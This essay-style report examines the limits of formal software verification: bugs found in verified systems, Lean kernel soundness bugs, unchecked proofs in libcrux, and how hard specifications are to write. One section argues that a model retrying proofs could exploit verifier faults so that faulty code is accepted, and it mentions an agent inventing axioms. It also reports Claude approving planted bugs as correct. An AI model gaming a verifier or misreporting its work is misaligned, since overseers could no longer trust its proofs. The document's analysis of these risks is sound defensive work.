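All three also depend on the operating system, the hardware and the scripts that run the verifier and report its result. Dafny and Verus both use Z3, so a bug in Z3 could make both accept the same false claim. The Verus proof covers only the portible version of curve25519-dalek, so a build that selects a version for special processor instructions runs unproved code.

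In his presentation *Lean*, De Moura writes, "You only need to trust the small kernel," which is roughly right for a theorem in mathematics. But someone who runs a verified program also has to trust everything that turns it into machine instructions and carries them out.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in IronFleet, which uses Dafny, and in Verdi and Chapar, which use Rocq. Each system keeps copies of its data on several servers. The researchers read the code and specifications, checked whether bugs from one system also occurred in the others, and ran the systems with a tool that duplicated network packets, interrupted disk writes and produced spurious operating system errors. They found 16 bugs in more than eight months.

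| Location of the bug | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The protocol that keeps the copies consistent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The protocols are the hardest part to get right, and the proofs seem to have worked for them. Over one year, developers of four unverified systems confirmed 12 protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing bug totals between the verified and unverified systems, because the unverified ones are much larger and have many more users.

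Most of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. One of Verdi's bugs lost data. The server regularly saved a snapshot to disk, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between those steps destroyed both. Another crash happened inside code that Rocq had generated from a verified function. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function called itself so many times that it ran out of stack memory. The proof didn't cover stack memory use.

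IronFleet's worst bug was in its build tool, which ran Dafny on each file and read the report. If Z3 crashed, the report listed zero errors and then the crash, but the build tool stopped reading after the zero. A crash therefore made it accept any program, including one that asserted "false". Z3 did crash in practice, because the package contained libraries for the wrong kind of processor.

### Proofs that nobody ran

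Newer cases in cryptography look similar. The company Cryspen develops libcrux, a library in Rust with proofs in F\*, another language with a solver-based verifier. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) presents 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in code without proofs, and one of these, a byte-order mistake, caused decryption failures in Signal.

The other four were in specifications and proofs. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), a post from Kobeissi's company, describes a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095, all fit in a single bit. A working verifier would have rejected the lemma, but the build settings classed the file as slow and accepted slow files without checking their proofs. Symbolic Software found no automated run that changed the setting. Cryspen's documentation listed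 the file as fully verified.

Unchecked proofs also hid two errors in the specification. In both cases the Rust code was right, so a real attempt at the proof would have failed and exposed the mismatch.

Bhargavan (2026) gives Cryspen's side in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He writes that no bugs had been found in the verified code, and that every change must pass verification again before the team accepts it. Symbolic Software published its reply the same day. It sells audits and was in an open dispute with Cryspen, but it names the files and settings, so anyone can check this part of its account.

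Bhargavan's experience with an older library, HACL\*, is consistent with the 2017 study. In nine years, the team twice found errors in specifications. More often, users found bugs in the roughly 1,800 lines of unverified C that accompany 135,000 lines generated from verified code.

### A sum that is right on paper and wrong in the machine

The zlib program in Lean has been tested in a similar way. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent ran the program on more than 105 million generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the Lean code, but it found that the archive parser, which had no theorems, accepted any size stated in a ZIP file without checking it and could exhaust the computer's memory. It also found a bug in Lean's runtime that affected every version of Lean up to then.

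To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n, where the extra 24 are for its own records. A proof that the space is sufficient seems trivial:

24 + n ≥ n

This holds for all whole numbers. But the runtime uses 64-bit numbers, which go back to 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1.

| n | 24 + n in mathematics | 24 + n in 64 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 2⁶⁴ − 25 | 2⁶⁴ − 1 | 2⁶⁴ − 1 |
| 2⁶⁴ − 24 | 2⁶⁴ | 0 |
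| 2⁶⁴ − 1 | 2⁶⁴ + 23 | 23 |

In the last row, the runtime reserves 23 bytes and then lets the program read far more data into them. The claim fails for only 24 of the 2⁶⁴ possible values of n, so a test that picked n at random would almost never find the problem. But a small ZIP file that declares the largest possible size triggers it immediately.

The correct statement about the machine is

(24 + n) mod 2⁶⁴ ≥ n

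which is true exactly when n ≤ 2⁶⁴ − 25. A verifier that models 64-bit arithmetic demands this limit as a precondition. Verus does so for Rust code, which is why it rejected `octuple` without a limit on the input. The ordinary integers of Dafny and Lean have no upper limit when the program runs, so they match the proof. The mismatch appears when such a program passes a number to code that uses fixed-size integers, as the zlib program did here.

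One of the vulnerabilities in hpke-rs had the same cause. The library numbers its encrypted messages with a 32-bit counter, and no number may occur twice under the same key. After about 4.3 billion messages, the counter returns to 0 and the numbers repeat. In a proof that treats the counter as unbounded, the numbers would never repeat.

### When the verifier accepts a false claim

A soundness bug lets a verifier accept a false claim. The term is unrelated to sound specifications. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes such a bug in cvc5, a solver similar to Z3. An overflow check in the wrong place caused it.

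Researchers look for faults in verifiers by feeding them random programs. *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers* (2026) does this for the VerCors verifier and cites similar work on Dafny. Many of the faults are crashes, which can be harmful if a build tool mistakes a crash for success, as IronFleet's did. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), Donaldson discusses random testing of Dafny's verifier and compiler but doubts that such bugs are dangerous in practice. A search found no published account of a soundness bug in Verus, though such bugs may exist.

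Lean's kernel is much smaller, but it had several soundness bugs in 2026. The Lean (2026) release notes for 22 July describe one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It could be exploited only if a malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel, so the comparator tool, which checks proofs separately, was safe.

Comparator was vulnerable to the next bug. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, on 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, that he had produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "false", and the developers had a fix within an hour of his report.

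Lean's compiled code has also behaved differently from the definitions used in its proofs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function that extracts part of a text. If the starting position was extremely large, the function's definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Because Lean can use the result of compiled code in a proof, a user could prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from that prove any statement. Lean lists this reliance on the compiler as an extra axiom, so a reviewer who checks the proof's axioms can reject it. But this check doesn't protect someone who runs a verified program containing the function, because the compiled program can differ from the definition even if the proof is valid.

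### What each remedy leaves open

Several people have written independent versions of Lean's kernel, including nanoda in Rust and lean4lean in Lean. According to a Lean presentation, disagreements between these versions expose bugs that no single version would reveal. Lean's developers also run a public collection of tests for kernels. For example, *Test "nat-rec-rules"* contains a false proof that every correct kernel must reject, because the proof relies on a faulty rule about the natural numbers.

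Checking a proof with two kernels is safer than relying on one, but both can be wrong. Nanoda didn't have the bug behind the Collatz disproof, but Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that it accepted the proof too. The proof also exploited a separate bug in nanoda, according to Lean's release notes. A later release fixed another kernel bug that allowed a false proof. Lean's developers found that nanoda accepted that proof as well, though they believe lean4lean would not. The second kernel is also optional in Lean's *Comparator*, so users have to install it and turn it on. Even several kernels cannot detect a fault in the compiler or the runtime.

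Proofs about compiled code, such as AlphaProof Code's, require trust in a description of the processor instead of in the compiler. Ho and colleagues test their descriptions of special processor operations against real hardware. Choosing a different compiler means having to trust that one instead. For example, AWS uses a program for protecting private data that was proved correct in Lean. A purpose-built translator replaces Lean's compiler, so the translator must be trusted.

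The proof must also be about the right compiled program. In an example from *Pre-QED* (2026), a small test program opens some data, reads from it once and closes it. A prover showed that the compiled test program can't crash on any input up to 64 megabytes. The library it calls still has a bug. It limits the length of each read to the size of all the data rather than to what is left, so a read after the first can run past the end. The test program doesn't trigger the bug because it reads only once, from the beginning.

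Another option is a verified compiler such as CompCert. Fonseca and colleagues cite a study by Yang and others that found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. Eleven of the bugs were in CompCert, but according to kirancodes.me, all of those were in its unverified front end, not its verified optimisations. CompCert compiles C, so it doesn't directly help with a program in Rust, and its proof still depends on the description of the processor.

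Ordinary tests can check the parts that proofs don't cover. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for the connecting code, the specifications and the verification tools, and these tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs they found. One simple test gives the verifier a program that it must reject. This would have exposed the problem with IronFleet's build tool, and a false lemma in a slow file would have exposed the one in libcrux.

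Testing can continue while the program is in use. *From Specs to Apps* (Said, Morio, et al., 2026) uses a monitor to check the behavior of Signal's desktop app and WhatsApp's web version against formal models of the protocol. The monitor reports any recorded step that the model doesn't allow. But it checks only the paths that the app takes during monitoring, it can't detect leaks through timing, and people have to trust the code that records the steps.

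### Does a model that searches for proofs raise the risk?

Fonseca and colleagues attribute the good record of verified components to redundancy. A verified component can fail only if the code has a bug and the specification or the verifier has another that hides it. If programmers make both mistakes by accident, the two mistakes will rarely match. This reasoning also supports Donaldson's view that bugs in verification tools do little harm.

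This reasoning is weaker for a model that keeps trying until the verifier accepts something. If the code violates its specification, no valid proof exists, so any proof the verifier accepts must exploit a fault in the verifier. Retrying raises the odds of this, as it does with a weak contract. If each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploiting a fault, 100,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A model that understands the verifier could need fewer attempts. Fonseca and colleagues noted in 2017 that correct tools matter more if the programmer is an adversary.

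AI tools helped find four such faults in 2026: the July kernel bug, the Collatz disproof, the text function and the runtime overflow. In at least three of them, people were using the tools to look for faults or review code, so these cases are weak evidence of what a model does when someone only asks it for a proof. A search found no documented case of a model exploiting a kernel bug on its own to get a faulty program accepted. CryptoProver's agent invented axioms instead, which Verus allows.

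Faults outside the kernel may be easier to trigger. Jason Rute wrote in the Lean community's chat in May 2025 that DeepSeek researchers had trusted Lean's front end too much in their work on proofs. If the front end drops a theorem, the kernel never receives it and so reports no errors. Rute proposed comparing the theorems before and after and checking the axioms in the kernel, much as comparator now does.

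The same search also helps defenders, since developers fixed most of these faults within hours or days of a report. Whether the overall risk rises or falls depends on who finds the next fault first. People can't rely on reading the proofs instead. According to the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. It has about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could check by hand.

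The Collatz disproof attracted attention because it claimed to settle a famous problem. A false proof that an obscure function meets its contract would look like any other proof, and people might notice the error only when the program gave a wrong answer.

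## For which software is the approach workable?

Even a perfect verifier needs a contract to check code against, and for much of the world's software nobody has managed to write one. The approach can therefore be used only where people can agree on what a program must do, and it is worth the effort only if that agreement lasts.

### The case for verifying most software

Kleppmann argues that for most systems, bugs cost less than a proof like seL4's, which took about half a person-day per line of code. Users also bear much of the cost of bugs, so developers have less reason to pay for preventing them. If models make proofs cheap, verification could become worthwhile for more systems. Kleppmann expects people to stop looking at AI-written code, just as they don't look at compiler-generated machine code, and he suspects that culture will soon limit verification more than technology does.

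In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura wants to rebuild the software that everything else depends on, including cryptography, compression, parsers, compilers and database engines such as SQLite. A verified SQLite would come with a proof that a crash during a write can't corrupt the database. He argues that anyone who builds on verified components inherits their proofs. This works only if the contracts are compatible, and the ones for Signal and curve25519-dalek aren't automatically compatible.

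Paltenghi and Chandra (2026), who work at Meta, focus more on everyday software in *AfterVibe*. They argue that people should mainly write and review specifications, and treat code as something an agent can regenerate. Their tool has a model write a specification from finished AI-written code and the conversation that led to it. A second agent, which has seen neither the code nor the conversation, rebuilds the program from the specification alone. On 72 tasks from a company's internal projects, the rebuilt code averaged 5.06 out of 6 for agreement with the original, and the specifications were 5.6 times shorter than the code changes.

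So ordinary software may well have a shorter description. But these specifications are in English, which no verifier can check, and language models did much of the grading. The specifications can also be detailed, and the one for a clean-up utility lists 34 requirements. The model works partly from the finished code, so it can copy a mistake into the specification, as in the free-delivery example. Paltenghi and Chandra haven't yet studied how well people review the results.

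### When nobody knows what the program should do

Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, often can't find a usable specification to start from. Its *Specifications Don't Exist* describes typical conversations with clients. When Galois reports that a system behaves differently from its documentation, the client replies that it doesn't matter, or that they changed that six months ago. Galois also asks whether the specification should allow some behaviour, and finds that the client has never thought about the situation.

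The PDF file format is hard to formalise, even though it has an official standard and many working readers. Many files break the standard, and users blame the reader when a file won't open, so each reader repairs faulty files in its own way. Two readers may therefore interpret the same file differently. Galois spent several years trying to formalise the format. For most files in a large collection, it couldn't say whether they were good or bad, and its finished specification doesn't match what existing readers do or settle what they should do.

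Software that many people use at once has a similar problem. Bogdan Vasilescu, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, says in The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* that "you can't always specify what it means for computer code to be correct." Metz adds in The New York Times that designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong once people use an application. Sometimes people also disagree about what they want. De Moura acknowledges that a specification for a voting system encodes values, and that publishing it makes the disagreement visible but doesn't resolve it.

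Galois predicts that once proofs are easy to produce, people will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck. Galois also considers most of the software on de Moura's list suitable, so the two disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Galois's argument conflicts more with Kleppmann's prediction that verification will become mainstream.

An AI model can always write the missing specification, but that may make matters worse. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proof and now run the company Proofcraft, warn that automating specifications with AI can give developers a false sense of security, according to Inc. Russia. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a distributed database. Claude returned roughly the model printed in the paper that introduced Etcd's algorithm.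 That model passed every check but bore little resemblance to Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such specifications scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the real system.

Another example from Tolmach and Klaus starts from the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 5 × 9 = 45). A model translated the claim into Lean and declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the precondition is never true and the false claim becomes provable. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in showing that experts are still necessary, but anyone can check this example by hand.

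### What a proof leaves out about the world

A correct specification of a program can still leave out most of what its users worry about. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the landing software wouldn't make it fail. The guarantee didn't cover the descent through the atmosphere or a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

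The philosopher James Fetzer made the general argument in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that a proof can establish facts about a program as a mathematical object, but not how a physical machine will behave when running it.

Dickson applies this to proposals for proving that AI systems are safe. Proving that a DNA synthesiser never makes anything harmful would require a model of what any sequence does to a human body. A reader objects that the proposals also include narrower guarantees, such as that a synthesiser can't make certain known pathogens. Such a guarantee is more realistic, because a contract can require the control software to refuse every sequence on a list. Biologists would still have to judge whether the list is long enough.

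### From compilers to learned models

According to Galois, a useful specification is mathematically simple and easy to reason about, has a clear boundary and the agreement of users and designers, and changes little when the system changes. The table applies these criteria to several kinds of software.

| Software | What a contract could require | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Compilers | The output behaves as the source program prescribes | Long definitions of both languages |
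| Cryptography | The results match a published standard | Leaks through timing |
| Access control | No request succeeds if a rule forbids it | Whether the rules express the right policy |
| Parsers | The program accepts exactly the valid files | Formats such as PDF, where nobody agrees on what is valid |
| Tax, benefits and insurance | The results follow the legal rules | Long lists of rules that change |
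| User interfaces and social networks | A few properties, such as who can see a message | No agreed definition of correct behaviour |
| Systems with learned models | Limits on what the surrounding software does | No formal definition of the right answer |

The C compiler CompCert is a real example of software well suited to the approach. It took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Developers can add an optimisation without changing the main theorem, because the meaning of C stays the same. Galois thinks people could verify GCC, a much larger compiler, in the same way, and that only the expense has prevented it.

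Programs that follow legal or industry rules are in the middle. The rules exist outside the code, and verifying that a program follows them can be worthwhile. Researchers in France have used formal verification to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits, as Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. But a model may get the rules wrong. Zietsman (2026) planted a bug in a function that calculates an aircraft's fuel reserve, swapping the 30 minutes for jets with the 45 minutes for piston aircraft. Claude reviewed the function five times without a specification, and each time it approved the code and stated the swapped values as the official rule. Test scenarios based on the real rule caught the bug, as expected, because Zietsman had written them with this bug in mind, but someone still had to supply the rule.

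Self-driving cars are at the other end. Their developers verify some properties of the onboard software, but Dickson points out that no car comes with a proof that it won't crash. The program has to recognise a pedestrian from camera images, and no formula defines which images contain one. A learned model can have a contract if its task can be formally specified. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a neural network that learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted a Python program from it, and the researchers proved in Dafny that this program adds any numbers correctly. He calls it a toy example, and the proof covers only the extracted program, which the network might not match on every input.

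Most applications mix these kinds. In *The Specification Spectrum*, Livshits therefore advises engineers to verify a mathematical core and concentrate on its boundary, because even a perfect core has to exchange data with unverified databases and caches.

### Contracts that rule out one kind of harm

Software without a full contract can still have a partial one, which guarantees only that a particular harm can't occur. A partial contract removes the harmful pairs from the set Allowed but leaves in every other wrong answer. For example, Rust's compiler guarantees that safe Rust code has no memory errors, and programmers don't have to write a specification.

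Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest example so far, a project with the verification company Theorem on 123 open-source libraries. The team started from fuzz tests, small programs that run a library on huge numbers of generated inputs to check for crashes. Claude turned each test into a theorem that no input within stated limits causes a crash, then wrote the proof. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, the proofs cover 239 entry points, total about 180 million lines, and were all checked by Rocq. One bug the project uncovered, in an image decoder, needed nearly 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory to trigger.

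The project could grow this large because "does not crash" means much the same for every library, so nobody had to define, for example, what an image decoder should output. The proofs apply only to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors, in a simulated version of Linux.

A decoder that always returns a black image would pass too. Bugs that break a program's own rules without necessarily crashing it are common. Anthropic studied 21 old bugs of this kind in libraries such as SQLite, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) gives the results for Claude Mythos 5.

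| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when told the broken rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 | 1 |

The improvement came partly from hints, because the researchers supplied the exact rule that each bug broke. But they used no verifier, so writing down a rule can help even if nobody proves that the program follows it.

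Some partial contracts come close to what users care about most. Users of zlib need to get their data back intact, and the zlib theorem guarantees that decompression restores the original data. The theorem doesn't guarantee that compression makes the data smaller, because two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy it.

For someone overseeing a model they don't trust, the choice between a full and a partial contract depends on what could go wrong. Suppose a model writes and regularly updates a company's payment software. A full contract would include every discount, tax rule and due date. A partial contract could require only that the program never pays an invoice twice and never pays an account outside an approved list. A reviewer can read that in a minute, and it stays the same when the discounts change. But a program that meets the partial contract could still pay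 a supplier too much, or never pay at all.

If the main aim is to limit damage, a few short prohibitions are probably a better use of reviewers' attention than a full contract. The full contract is stronger in theory, but the Python programmers missed about half of the errors in single assertions, so reviewers would probably miss some in a long list of rules. The prohibitions are a partial contract, though, and cover only the harms that someone thought to list. They aren't enough if people depend on the output being correct, as with encryption.

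### Investment and use in late 2026

Investors are betting that the approach will spread. The Indian Express reports that Axiom raised $200 million in March 2026 at a valuation of $1.6 billion, and that its rival Harmonic was worth $1.45 billion. In October a new company, &Truth, announced $70 million in funding without naming its investors (Kim, 2026, *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*). A smaller start-up, Sequent, raised $2.2 million in November to prove that software obeys its safety rules (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*).

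These sums reflect expectations, and the known uses are much narrower. Amazon's Cedar and Microsoft's SymCrypt are both near the favourable end of the range. De Moura is also a vice-president at Amazon's cloud business (Lorica, 2026, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*). Inc. Russia reports that chip makers, including Nvidia, are testing Harmonic's agent. Apple has verified a cryptographic library, but the checks take so long that Apple is cautious about updates. Will Wilson, who runs the testing company Antithesis, says that his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification and that its own tests then found more defects in the code. He has a commercial interest in testing, but the bugs in verified systems described above support his point.

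Some developers use formal methods only to look for bugs. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Opus 5.5 formalise a software kit in Lean and got 16 sets of fixes. A faulty specification does less harm here, because people can check each reported bug against the real code and throw the specification away afterwards.

### Keeping a specification current

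Writing a specification involves decisions that no model can make alone. For a queue that several threads use at once, Tolmach and Klaus list questions that must be answered before any proof can begin, such as whether memory can run out and which operations other threads can interrupt. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that verifying a cryptographic system took one to two times as long as writing the paper about the system. That is fast by past standards, and the verification found a bug, but the paper about the system had already defined what to prove.

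A post by the software consultancy Tweag (2026) describes a small experiment in which a specialist in formal proofs wrote only specifications and let a model generate all the code. The specialist found the model's proofs promising but wasn't convinced that this was a good or efficient way to program.

When a company changes its discounts, someone has to change the contract and review it again, whereas making a sorting routine faster requires no new contract. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* claims that many, if not most, changes to ordinary software affect the specification, for example because they add a side effect or alter the form of the output. The essay describes this as folklore in the field, without hard data, and a search found no published figures on what companies spend to keep specifications up to date.

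This matters even if proofs took no effort. If the payment software's full contract changed 50 times a year and one change in ten contained a mistake, reviewers as accurate as the Python programmers would approve two or three wrong contracts a year, and the code would be correctly proved to meet them.
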